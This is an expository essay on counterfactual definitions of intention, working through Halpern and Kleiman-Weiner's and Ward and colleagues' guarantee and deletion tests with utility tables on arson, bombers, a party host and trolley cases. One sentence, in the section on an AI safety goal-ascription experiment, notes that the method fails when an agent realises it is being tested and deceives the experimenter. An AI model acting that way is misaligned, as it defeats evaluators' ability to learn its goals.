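# Defining intention by counterfactual tests on an agent's choice of policy

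## What is it to intend an outcome, and what do the formal accounts need?

An agent intends an outcome when bringing it about is part of why the agent acts. Someone who waters her plants to make them grow intends the growth, but not the small rise in her water bill, even though she knowingly causes it. Philosophers and lawyers have long made this distinction in words, and since 2015 a few computer scientists and cognitive scientists have tried to define it mathematically with a counterfactual test. The test changes the situation so that the outcome no longer gives the agent a reason to act, for instance because it will happen anyway. If the agent's best course of action then changes too, the agent intended the outcome.

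Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, built a counterfactual test for intention from a theory of causation and a theory of rational choice. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revised the test and applied it to trained AI systems.

Several other concepts depend on the definition of intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat moral responsibility as a combination of causation, blameworthiness and intention, and note that people do not usually hold an agent responsible for an accident. The law separates direct intention, which covers what the accused wanted as an end or a means, from oblique intention, which covers side effects that the accused knew to be virtually certain. The traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive. Ward and colleagues report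 that some researchers who study lying by language models have left intent out of their definition because nobody had clearly defined it for such systems. They also report that a group working on manipulation wrote only that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive. Ward and colleagues find that phrase imprecise, and offer their definition of intention partly to replace it.

### Three things called intention

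The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists three uses of the word, a division that goes back to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). On Monday Bob may intend to burn down his garage on Friday, which is an intention for the future that he can have before he has bought any petrol. On Friday he strikes the match intentionally rather than by accident. He also strikes it with the intention of collecting the insurance money.

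The three do not always occur together. A person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book has an intention for the future, but she is not yet doing anything with that intention. A person who drums his fingers for no particular reason does so intentionally, but with no further aim. The encyclopedia also describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern, and who keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. On its account, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm.

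The formal accounts define the intention with which an agent acts, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a separate, shorter condition for whether the agent intended the action itself. If a definition implies that Bob did not intend to destroy something, he may still have destroyed it intentionally, as with the man at the pump. The accounts also leave aside what the encyclopedia calls the principal task of the philosophy of intention, explaining what unites the three uses.

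### End, means and side effect

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance payment, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

The money is Bob's end. The loss of the garage is his means. He would rather keep the garage, but he cannot claim for a building that is still standing. The loss of the car is a side effect, meaning an outcome he causes that is neither his end nor his means. In this case, he causes it knowingly. Bob directly intends to get the money and to lose the garage, but not to lose the car.

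Under the simple test of Ward and colleagues, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. If the insurer were going to pay Bob in any case, he would no longer want to burn his garage, so he intended to collect the payment. If a falling tree were going to crush Alice's car in any case, Bob would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from a differently worded question, whether the agent would still act if the action had no effect on the outcome. This allows two rival tests, a deletion test that removes the outcome and a guarantee test that ensures it whatever the agent does. Both tests give the same results for Bob's money and Alice's car.

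### A model of the garage fire

Bob's case is easy to settle in words. Cases with several reasons or an element of luck are harder, and for those the formal accounts use a *structural causal model*. This is a set of variables, each with an equation for how its value depends on the others. Ward and colleagues give Bob's case as a diagram without numbers. The equations, probabilities and utilities below are illustrative and don't come from a published source.

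Each variable takes the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- D: Bob lights the fire.
- G: the garage burns down.
- I: the insurer pays.
- C: Alice loses her car.

Two background variables stand for what Bob does not control. A is 1 if the insurer is willing to accept a claim, which Bob thinks 90% likely. P is 1 if Alice has parked beside the garage, which happens half the time, independently of A. Bob can see whether the car is there before he decides. He cannot see what the insurer will do. The equations are:

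- G = D
- I = G × A
- C = G × P
- U = 100 × I − 40 × G − 10 × C

The last line is Bob's utility, a number that measures how good the result is for him. He values the payment at 100 and the garage at 40, and he minds a little about Alice's car, at 10. D has no equation because Bob chooses its value. A model like this, in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others are its utilities, is called a *structural causal influence model*.

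A *setting* is one full assignment of values to the background variables. This example has four, one for each combination of A and P. Given the setting and Bob's action, solving the equations in order gives the value of every other variable. If A = 1, P = 1 and Bob lights the fire, then G = 1, I = 1, C = 1 and U = 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. If the insurer refuses the claim and all else stays the same, U = −50.

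A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for each thing it may observe. Bob observes only whether the car is there, so he has four policies: always light the fire, light it only when the car is away, light it only when the car is there, or never light it. His choice of policy supplies the missing equation for D.

Since Bob does not know the setting, he compares policies by *expected utility*, the average utility over all settings, weighted by their probabilities. If he always lights the fire, he can expect 0.9 × 100 − 40 − 10 = 40 when the car is there and 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50 when it is away. Each happens half the time, so the policy's expected utility is 45. Lighting the fire only when the car is away gives 25, lighting it only when the car is there gives 20, and never lighting it gives 0. Bob's best policy is therefore to always light the fire.

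### Fixing the payment

The test is what Bob would do if the insurer were going to pay anyway. The formal accounts express this with an *intervention*, which overrides a variable's equation with a set value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To guarantee the payment, we replace I = G × A with I = 1.

This differs from learning that the insurer has paid. In the original model the insurer pays only after a fire, so anyone who learns of a payment can infer that the garage has burned down. After the intervention, the payment is no longer evidence of a fire. Bob has the money whether or not there is a fire, and we have to ask again what he should do about the garage.

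The table gives the expected utility of each policy in the original model and after three separate interventions.

| Bob's policy | No intervention | Payment guaranteed (I = 1) | Loss of garage guaranteed (G = 1) | Loss of car guaranteed (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always light the fire | 45 | 55 | 45 | 40 |
| Only when the car is away | 25 | 80 | 45 | 15 |
| Only when the car is there | 20 | 75 | 45 | 15 |
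| Never light the fire | 0 | 100 | 45 | −10 |

With the payment guaranteed, Bob's best policy is never to light the fire. He keeps both the garage and the money, for a total of 100, whereas lighting the fire was originally worth 45. So he intended to collect the payment. The conclusion also holds under a less generous intervention, which gives Bob the money only in the settings where lighting the fire would have earned it, and not where the insurer would have refused his claim. Never lighting the fire is then worth 90.

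The loss of the garage also passes the test, by a narrower margin. If lightning were going to burn the garage down, all four policies would be worth 45, because the fire, the claim and the damage to the car would follow whatever Bob did. Not lighting the fire would then be exactly as good as lighting it, which is all the test requires. Bob therefore intended to destroy his garage, even though the loss costs him 40 and he would have avoided it if he could. This is the result we want, because destroying the garage was a means to his end.

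With the loss of the car guaranteed, the best alternative to lighting the fire in all cases is worth 15, far below 45, so Bob did not intend to destroy the car. In this model he would prefer to spare the car, but not if that meant giving up 100. The conclusion therefore does not depend on his being indifferent to Alice.

The calculation assumes that Bob knows about the guarantee before he chooses. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) separates interventions that an agent learns of before it selects a policy from interventions that come afterwards. If the insurer has secretly resolved to pay Bob in any event, he still burns the garage and ends up with an expected 55. He leaves the garage standing only if he learns of the guarantee in time. A test of his reasons therefore has to use a guarantee that he learns of before he chooses.

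It also assumes that Bob would choose whichever policy has the highest expected utility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state this assumption openly and use it to work out what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. If an agent acts on impulse or out of habit, the table might be a poor guide to what the agent would do, even if every entry is correct.

### Compared with what?

The test also requires a *reference set*, the alternative actions or policies with which it compares the chosen one. In the table, these are the three policies that Bob did not adopt. A reference set containing only "never light the fire" would give the same verdicts on the money, the garage and the car.

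The choice of reference set can change the verdict. Suppose that Bob could also have flooded the garage, with the same chance of a payment, a loss of 60 instead of 40, and no harm to the car. Flooding is worth 90 − 60 = 30. If the reference set contains only flooding, the payment fails the test, because even with the money guaranteed, flooding is worth only 40, while the fire is worth 45. This makes some sense, since the money explains why Bob destroyed the garage but not why he chose fire over water. But it means that whether Bob intended to collect the money depends on which of those two choices we are asking about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge the worry that a free choice of reference set allows ad hoc verdicts, but reply that a natural default often exists, because people tend to compare what they are doing with doing nothing, or with what everyone expects of them.

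The test derives intention from the probabilities, equations and utilities in the model. Ward and colleagues observe that the older belief-desire-intention frameworks in AI usually take intention as a primitive notion instead. They add that such frameworks are hard to combine with statistical learning, and so are of little use for judging the intentions of machine-learning systems.

### Whose model?

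So far the equations could be read either as the facts or as what Bob believes. Suppose his insurance had lapsed the week before and he had not noticed. The true equation for the payment is then I = 0, so always lighting the fire is worth −45 and never lighting it is worth 0. Because the fire has no effect on the payment, under these equations Bob cannot have intended to bring about the payment by lighting it. Yet the money was his only reason for lighting it. The model must therefore contain the equations Bob believes, including the false one.

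An agent's beliefs can also rule out an intention that the facts would suggest. Ward and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which Louis wants to kill his uncle and has a plan for doing it. On the way to his uncle's house, he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Although Louis wanted his uncle dead, he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. In a model of the facts, the pedestrian's death is the uncle's death and gives Louis what he wants, but in a model of Louis's beliefs the two deaths are separate variables, and the pedestrian's death does not give him what he wants.

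Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention from the agent's point of view. Their definition uses an *epistemic state*, which consists of a probability distribution over causal models and their settings, together with a utility function. An agent can therefore be unsure about the equations as well as the background facts. When assessing blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not always use the agent's own probabilities. A driver who has had several bottles of beer may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor who never read the warnings may sincerely think a drug safe for a patient with a heart condition. Neither belief should excuse the harm, so the doctor should be judged by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the literature. Someone can thus deserve blame for an outcome he did not intend.

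Nobody can inspect another agent's equations directly, but Halpern and Piermont (2024) show in *Subjective Causality* that one can, in principle, infer them from the agent's choices. If an agent's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, one can construct a causal model, a probability distribution and a utility function that together account for those preferences. The paper also characterises when the causal model is unique. This method requires a whole pattern of preferences, whereas a court or an engineer usually has to judge a single choice.

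Hammond and colleagues grant that intent arguably makes sense only relative to the agent's own beliefs, but suggest that an objective model of the facts may better suit a third party, such as an arbiter or a system designer. Ward and colleagues also use an objective model to infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour. The observer must then assume that the agent represents the situation as the observer does, which would be false for Louis, and for Bob once his cover had lapsed.

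## Which counterfactual should the test use: the outcome absent, or the outcome guaranteed?

Even if everyone agrees on what Bob believes, we can remove his reason for setting the fire in more than one way. We could suppose that the insurer will pay whether or not there is a fire, or that it will pay nothing even after one. The choice doesn't affect the verdict on Bob, but it does affect the verdict on some other agents.

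### Deletion and guarantee

Take an agent who chooses an action that produces some outcome, over an alternative that does not.

Under the *deletion test*, we suppose that the action no longer produces the outcome. If the agent would then prefer the alternative, she intended the outcome.

Under the *guarantee test*, we leave the action as it is and suppose that the outcome would also occur if the agent chose the alternative. If the alternative is then at least as good as the action, the agent intended the outcome.

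Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start by asking whether an agent would still act if her action could not affect the outcome, which leaves open whether the outcome occurs. The deletion test supposes that it fails to occur whatever she does, and the guarantee test supposes that it occurs whatever she does. One of their examples includes both readings. A man plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with a woman named Sibella, and he will gain from both deaths. The bomb might not affect whether Rufus lives, either because he is about to die of a heart attack or because he is wearing a bomb-proof vest. The bomber would go ahead in either case to kill Sibella, so the example gives no reason to prefer one reading.

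Their formal definition is a guarantee test because it gives the alternative action the outcomes that the chosen action would have produced. Ward and colleagues keep this guarantee in their formal definition. Two older tests, one from the philosophy of criminal law and one from moral philosophy, use the absence of the outcome instead.

### Duff's test of failure

The legal philosopher Duff (1990), in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, holds that someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she acts because she wants that result and believes her action might produce it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, point out that this account does not explicitly require planning, so they argue that even a system trained by trial and error, with no model of its surroundings, could have intentions.

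Duff explains the word "because" with two counterfactuals: the agent would not act this way without that desire and that belief, and she would switch to another action if she thought it would achieve the result much more efficiently. The first is close to the deletion test because, in a model of the agent's beliefs, if an action no longer produces the result, she no longer expects it to.

Duff considers a man who returns a lost wallet for the reward, but who would have returned it anyway because he thinks people should return lost property. Duff argues that "for the reward" is an incomplete description of the man's reasons. The man wanted to get the reward *or* to return the property, and he would not have acted if he had expected to do neither. The counterfactual test works for this longer description, but we still have no way to test for the reward on its own, even though it was one of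 his two reasons.

To separate intended effects from side effects, Duff adds a *test of failure*: an agent intended an expected effect if she would regard her action as a failure were the effect not to occur. Suppose a teacher gives a student named Pat the failing grade her essay deserves, knowing that this will hurt her and rather hoping that it will. If Pat turns out not to mind, the teacher has still given the essay the right grade, so he did not intend to hurt her, although he would have welcomed it.

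Duff applies the test to the English case of Mrs Hyam, who set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town. Her plan would have failed if the house had not caught fire, or if the fire had endangered and frightened nobody, but not if everyone had escaped unhurt. On Duff's account, she therefore intended to endanger the people in the house, but not to kill or injure them.

Duff argues that we must apply the test in light of what the agent believed when he acted. He uses this to answer a difficulty about means. A swindler writes a begging letter in which he pretends to be a poor widow, and the recipient sees through the story but sends money anyway. Because he got what he wanted, it might seem that his action did not fail and that he never intended to deceive her. But he thought he would get no money without deceiving her, so given what he believed, his plan would have failed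 if he did not deceive her.

An action can also fail partially. Duff describes a terrorist who plants a bomb and gives a warning because she wants it to explode but, if possible, not kill anyone. Her action would partially fail if anyone died, although preventing deaths was not her main aim. Duff thinks that whether she kills intentionally depends partly on normative questions, such as whether her precautions were adequate.

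Duff's test of failure removes the outcome, as deletion does, but we then ask whether the action would have achieved its purpose, rather than whether the agent would have acted at all. The answers can differ because an action can achieve its purpose and still not be worth doing.

### Telling intended from foreseen harm

Moral philosophers need a similar test for the *doctrine of double effect*, under which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the difference with two bombers. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die.

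The deletion and guarantee tests both distinguish the terror bomber from the tactical bomber. If the bombs were not going to kill any civilians, the terror bomber would have no reason to drop them, but the tactical bomber would still drop them. If the civilians were going to die anyway, with the same effect on the enemy, the terror bomber would not need to drop the bombs, but the tactical bomber would still have a target to destroy.

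Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, describes a common version of deletion called the "Counterfactual Test". If we decline to perform an act because it would not produce a certain effect, then we intended that effect. The test treats deletion as sufficient for intention, so a single case in which an agent's choice depends on an effect the agent does not intend would refute the test.

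### Deletion as an experiment

An informal proposal in the AI safety literature turns deletion into a repeated experiment. The experimenter suspects that an agent has a certain goal and works out which action would best achieve it. If the agent picks a different action, the experimenter concludes that it does not have the goal. If the agent picks the best action, the experimenter tells it that this action has no chance of achieving the goal and lets it choose again. An agent with the goal should switch to the next best action, then switch again when told that this one will not work either.

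The more rounds the agent passes, the more agency the experimenter ascribes to it. A rock passes none because it has no actions to choose from. An ant might pass a few: we can block its path to some sugar and see whether it finds another way. The method requires the agent to know enough to find the best action, and it fails if the agent realises it is being tested and tries to deceive the experimenter.

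The first round is a deletion test. In the later rounds, the experimenter also learns what the agent does after it gives up the first action, which is more useful to know in some cases.

### The party

Deletion and guarantee give different answers in a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, which Liao retells. A host wants to throw a party for fun. The party will leave a big mess, and he would not hold it if he had to clean up alone. But he foresees that his friends will feel indebted to him and will therefore help, so he goes ahead. Does he intend to make his friends feel indebted?

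Suppose the fun is worth 10 to him and cleaning up alone would be worth -12. These numbers, and those in the variations that follow, are illustrative.

| | Friends feel indebted | Friends do not feel indebted |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the party | 10 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The host is choosing between a party with indebted friends, worth 10, and an evening at home without them, worth 0.

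If the party no longer made his friends feel indebted, it would be worth −2 and he would stay at home. So under the deletion test, he intended the indebtedness.

Under the guarantee test, his friends would feel indebted even if he stayed at home. Staying at home is still worth 0, because their help is worth nothing to him when there is no mess to clean up. He would still rather have the party, so by this test he did not intend the indebtedness.

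If we suppose only that the party cannot affect how his friends feel, we can't tell whether he would hold it. We also need to specify how they feel, because he would hold the party if they will feel indebted anyway, but not if they never will.

The experiment from the previous part gives a clearer result. When the host is told that the party will not make his friends feel indebted, he cancels it, just as he would if indebtedness were his goal. But he then stays at home and does not look for another way to put his friends in his debt, which suggests that indebtedness was not his goal. Persistence of this kind can't be a requirement for intention in general, though. Kamm takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman the condition that someone who intends an outcome would try another way if the first one failed. Liao argues against this condition with the example of a guest who notices that a tray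 contains nuts to which his mortal enemy is deathly allergic, and who passes the tray when the enemy asks for it. The guest intends to kill him, even if he would not try again if the enemy decided not to eat.

### Acting because of an effect and acting in order to produce it

Kamm answers that the host acts *because* his friends will feel indebted, but not *in order* to make them feel indebted. Anyone who acts because an action will have an effect would not act without that effect, and so passes the Counterfactual Test. Kamm concludes that passing the test does not show that the person intended the effect.

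Liao reports that Kamm supports this with a distinction between primary and secondary reasons. The host's primary reason for the party is fun. The mess would defeat that reason by making the party not worth holding, but the friends' indebtedness prevents this. In Kamm's terms, it defeats a defeater. The host relies on their indebtedness, but his goal is not to produce it.

She also stresses that in such cases the agent does nothing extra to produce the effect. The guarantee test can detect extra effort if the reference set is large enough. Suppose the host can either order pizza, which would leave nobody feeling indebted, or cook an elaborate dinner, which would make his friends feel indebted but takes extra effort that lowers the party's value by 1. The dinner party is worth 9, the pizza party −2 and staying at home 0, so he cooks. If his friends would feel indebted over pizza too, the pizza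 party would be worth 10, and he would no longer want to cook. So he cooked the dinner intending to make his friends feel indebted. Comparing the dinner only with staying at home does not reveal this, because guaranteeing that his friends feel indebted does not make staying at home any better.

*Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) follows Kamm in distinguishing effects an agent intends from effects that motivate the action. It also defends a strict definition, on which an agent intends an effect only if it is the agent's end or the agent believes it is part of the causal sequence leading to that end. On this definition, if the host's end is fun, the host does not intend the friends' indebtedness, because the fun does not come from it.

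But one could say that the host's end is to have fun *without being left with the mess*. His friends' indebtedness then helps to produce what he wants, and looks like a means. Duff's method suggests this fuller description, since he says that a gunman who fires from a distance to avoid capture wants to kill his victim and not be caught. If we describe the host's aim this way, the party fails if nobody helps, whereas if his aim is only to have fun, the party succeeds and he merely regrets the lack of help. So we have to choose a description of the aim before we can apply the test of failure, but that description is much of what we wanted to use the test to find. The guarantee test avoids this dispute because it uses only the host's preferences.

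Pruss (2022) objects to the idea of a defeater. If a defeater is a fact that threatens to make the host's plan unreasonable, the mess is not one, because the host always knew that someone would clean it up. We could instead define a defeater as a fact that, considered alone, would make the plan seem unreasonable. Pruss replies that this definition would plausibly also cover the loop trolley case, where a trolley sent down a side track would circle back and kill five people if a man on the track did not stop it. He also describes a host whose friends will feel so indebted that they never leave a mess. The numbers in the table and the results of both tests would be the same for this host, whether or not anything counts as a defeater.

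Liao's main objections are that he doubts Kamm's distinction applies to the loop case and questions whether it matters morally, since he thinks people who act only "because of" an effect can still take advantage of others. Suppose we invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy his company. We would not go if we expected to pay, but we foresee that he will insist on paying. We do not invite him in order to make him pay, yet we seem to be exploiting his wealth. Liao thinks this is true even if we resolve to refuse his first offer. Kamm defends the host on the grounds that the guests only remove a threat they created and do not leave him better off than he would have been without them. Liao replies that friends should not merely aim to break even with each other.

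These objections may well weaken Kamm's use of the distinction in ethics, but they don't show that the deletion test works. Liao himself finds it plausible that the host did not throw the party to make his friends feel indebted. If that is right, passing the deletion test is not sufficient for intention. The test picks out every effect the agent would not have acted without, including effects that matter only because they offset a drawback of the action.

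### When the two tests disagree

The *margin* is the amount by which the agent prefers the chosen action to the alternative. Under the deletion test, the agent intended the outcome if it is worth more than the margin when it accompanies the chosen action. Under the guarantee test, the agent intended it if it is worth at least the margin when it accompanies the alternative. So if the outcome is worth the same with either action, the tests disagree only when its worth exactly equals the margin. They can also disagree when the outcome is worth more with one action than with the other, as with the host, whose friends are worth 12 to him after a party and nothing after a quiet night.

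Liao mentions a different party, which a candidate for a country club's board throws so that the guests will feel indebted and vote for him. Suppose the party is a chore with a utility of -3 for him, and the votes have a utility of 10. The votes would be worth just as much to him if he stayed at home, and both tests count the indebtedness as intended.

The guarantee test can also go wrong, as an example devised for this comparison shows. Nora has a noisy housemate who will go to a concert only if she does. The concert is worth 8 to her, while an evening at home is worth 9 if the house is quiet and 0 if it is noisy. She goes to the concert, and the house falls quiet. If the house were going to be quiet anyway, she would stay in, so the guarantee test implies that she went out intending to make it quiet. That is plainly wrong, since a quiet house does not benefit her while she is at the concert.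 She went out partly because of the noise, but not in order to end it. The deletion test handles her case correctly, because she would still go if her housemate stayed home and the noise continued.

| Action and outcome | Margin | Worth with the chosen action | Worth with the alternative | Intended, by deletion? | Intended, by guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's party, friends' indebtedness | 10 | 12 | 0 | Yes | No |
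| Candidate's party, guests' indebtedness | 7 | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Nora's concert, quiet house | 8 | 0 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Returning the wallet, reward | 8 | 5 | 5 | No | No |

We could require an outcome to pass both tests, which would give the right answers for the two parties and the concert, but not for Duff's wallet. In the last row, the reward is worth 5 to the man, doing the right thing is worth 5, and the trip costs him 2. Without the reward, he would still make the trip, for a total of 3. If he were guaranteed the reward either way, he would have 5 if he stayed and 8 if he went, so he would still go. Neither test counts the reward as intended, because each changes one outcome at a time and he has two reasons to go.

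## How do Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intending an outcome?

Any test that changes one outcome at a time fails for the man who returns a wallet for two reasons, but we can also change both outcomes together. If he would get the reward and the owner would get the wallet back whatever he did, staying at home would be worth 5 + 5 = 10 to him. The trip is worth only 8, so he would stay. The two outcomes therefore pass the guarantee test as a pair, although neither passes alone.

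A set of outcomes can pass the test even if it contains something irrelevant to the agent's reasons. For example, if we add the slight wear on the man's shoes to the pair, the larger set also passes. The formal accounts therefore use a *minimal set*, a set that passes the test but has no smaller part that passes.

### Removing nodes from a diagram

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) defines intention with *influence diagrams*, which are graphs whose nodes represent the agent's decisions, states of the world and utilities. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected total utility, and any departure from a default choice slightly reduces utility.

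They begin with the *best foreseen outcome*, which is the complete possible course of events under the agent's policy with the largest product of utility and probability. An intention is a set of nodes, with their values in that outcome, such that removing the nodes from the diagram would change the agent's best policy but removing any smaller part of the set would not.

They apply this to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and an agent can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. The five surviving is worth 5 and the one dying is worth −1. If we remove the nodes for the one person, the agent still throws the switch, so the death is a side effect. If we remove the nodes for the five, the agent has no reason to throw it, so she intends to save them.

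The definition applies to whole policies, so it covers plans with several steps. Suppose there is one person on the main track and five on the side track, and a second switch leads from the side track to an empty one. If an agent plans to throw both switches, nobody dies, even though throwing the first switch alone would kill the five. Under the definition, she intends to save all six people, because she would not throw the first switch if nobody were on the main track, or the second if nobody were on the side track.

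Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a single foreseen outcome because efficient planning programs often plan only for likely states and replan if something else happens. But their formula for the best foreseen outcome can pick one that is both worse and less likely than another. If a policy leads to a utility of −10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, the products of probability and utility are −9 and −2, so the formula picks the second outcome. Adding 100 to every utility doesn't change what the agent should do, but the products become 81 and 8, and the formula picks the first.

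It is also unclear what removing a node means. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds this part ambiguous and replaces removal with a rule that the node may take any value except its foreseen one. For a yes-or-no variable, this is the deletion test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, describing the same definition in 2018, write of fixing the nodes, which makes it a guarantee test. Kamm's party host therefore intended his friends' indebtedness on Ashton's reading but not on the 2018 one.

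### Intending an action

The 2018 definitions use structural causal models and spell out the guarantee in full. They need some notation, simplified here:

- s is a causal model together with a setting of its background variables, and Pr(s) is the probability the agent gives it.
- u is the agent's utility function, which gives a number to each *world*, a complete assignment of values to the other variables.
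- EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, now averaged over causal models as well as settings.
- EU(b, O ← a) is the expected utility of doing b instead, while the variables in the set O keep the values that a would have given them in each s.
- REF(a) is the reference set for a.

In the garage example, EU(b, O ← a) corresponds to the less generous guarantee, under which Bob gets the money only in the settings where his fire would have earned it.

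An agent intended an action a if she did a, had at least one other action available, and no available action b had a higher expected utility than a, so EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every b.

The definition requires that the agent had another option, so someone having an epileptic seizure does not intend what he does. Someone who obeys a gunman is harder to classify. He did not intend what he did if we model him as having no choice, but he did intend it if we allow that he could have refused and died.

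Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use this requirement to handle a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber could save himself by letting go of a rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Letting go may well have been his best option, so a test based on expected utility alone would count it as intended. They reply that by the time he let go, he had no alternative. This gives the right verdict, but we have to know that he let go by accident before we can list his options.

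The condition on expected utility also creates a problem when someone acts against her better judgement, such as by eating a second slice of cake. If her utilities reflect that judgement, stopping had a higher expected utility, so the definition implies that she did not intend to eat the second slice.

### Intending to affect a variable

For outcomes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with the variables an agent intends to affect and leave the particular values until later. An agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if some set O′, which contains O and may be equal to it, satisfies two clauses:

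- (a) EU(a) ≤ EU(b, O′ ← a) for at least one b in REF(a).
- (b) For every smaller set O\* inside O′, EU(a) > EU(b, O\* ← a) for every b in REF(a).

Clause (a) applies the guarantee test to the whole set O′. Once the variables in O′ have the values that a would give them, some alternative is at least as good as a. Clause (b) requires O′ to be minimal.

The definition allows O′ to be larger than O because an agent may have several reasons for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give utilities for Louis, the man who plants a bomb at his cousin Rufus's lunch table. He gains 50 if Rufus dies and 50 if Sibella dies. He would lose 200 by going to jail, but we can suppose he is sure he won't be caught, so planting the bomb is worth 100. If only one of the two is going to die anyway, leaving the bomb at home is worth 50, which is less than planting it. If both are going to die anyway, leaving it at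 home is worth 100, as much as planting it. The two deaths therefore form a minimal set, so Louis intends to affect both.

Clause (b) matters in the version where Louis gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's. The pair of deaths still passes clause (a), but so does Rufus's death alone, so the pair is not minimal and Sibella's death is a side effect.

The clause has to cover every smaller set, including those that leave out the outcome we are asking about. Ashton restates it with only the smaller sets that still contain O, and his main example shows why this matters. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on the plane will die. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, the deaths −30, and his alternative, an afternoon's shopping, 1. (Ashton leaves the disutility of the deaths open.) Planting the bomb is worth 70. Shopping would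 be worth −29 if the deaths were guaranteed, and 71 if both the payout and the deaths were guaranteed. Under Ashton's wording, we compare the pair only with the deaths alone, which fail, so we would have to conclude that the owner intends the deaths. Under the original wording, we also compare the pair with the payout alone, which passes because shopping would then be worth 101, so the pair is not minimal. Ashton himself concludes that the owner does not directly intend the deaths, as the original wording implies.

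### From a variable to its value

Suppose a doctor believes that removing part of the lung is the only hope for a patient with lung cancer. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this case to show that intending to affect a variable is not the same as intending the value it ends up with.

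Suppose the patient's survival is worth 100, the operation succeeds 60% of the time and itself subtracts 5, and the patient is certain to die without it. Operating is worth 55. If the patient's fate were guaranteed to be what it would have been with the operation, not operating would be worth 60, so the doctor intends to affect the patient's fate. But the guarantee covers both the settings in which the patient lives and those in which the patient dies, so we can't yet tell which result the doctor intended.

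An agent therefore intends to bring about a particular value o of O by doing a if three clauses hold:

- (a) She intends to affect O by doing a.
- (b) She gives some positive probability to a resulting in O = o.
- (c) No other value that she thinks a might produce has a higher expected utility than o.

(The printed version of clause (c) has the same value on both sides of the inequality. Ashton and Hammond and colleagues both restate it as a comparison between o and the other values.)

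The doctor thinks that either result is possible and prefers survival, so he intends the patient to survive, even if the patient dies. The three clauses don't require the intended outcome to occur. Ashton considers this an advantage because the law also punishes failed attempts, and because a system that must avoid certain intentions has to be able to check for them while it is planning.

Clause (b) sets no minimum probability. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that this sometimes clashes with ordinary speech. It seems strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient whose chance of complete remission is 30%. They would rather say that such people *hope* for these results.

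Ashton notes that the law treats long shots as no less intended than near certainties. One of his examples is a bomb on a plane with a 1.5% chance of going off. It would be odd for the plane's owner to plead that he had merely hoped to blow it up. The bomb and the lottery ticket are both long shots, so a low probability can't be the only reason "hopes" is the better word for the ticket. Adding a minimum probability to clause (b) would therefore bring the definition closer to ordinary speech about lotteries, but it would also excuse the bomber.

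Clause (c) is harder to defend because it admits only the best possible value, or values if several tie. Suppose an operation has a 5% chance of a complete cure and a 60% chance of ten good years. Under clause (c), the doctor intends the cure but not the ten good years, even though the ten years made the operation worth doing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that when we speak of hopes, it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes, such as any prize above $10,000 or a remission of ten years, but they do not build this into the definition. Ward and colleagues add that the best value may be one the agent cannot bring about, in which case clause (c) can select it and exclude the result the agent was working for.

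### Which alternatives belong in the reference set?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject the obvious general rule that the reference set contains every other action the agent could have taken. Their counterexample is a philanthropist named Daniel, who values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each programme has an overhead of 1. Programme 1 is worth 8, programme 2 is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0, so Daniel chooses programme 1. He seems to intend to support both schools and clinics.

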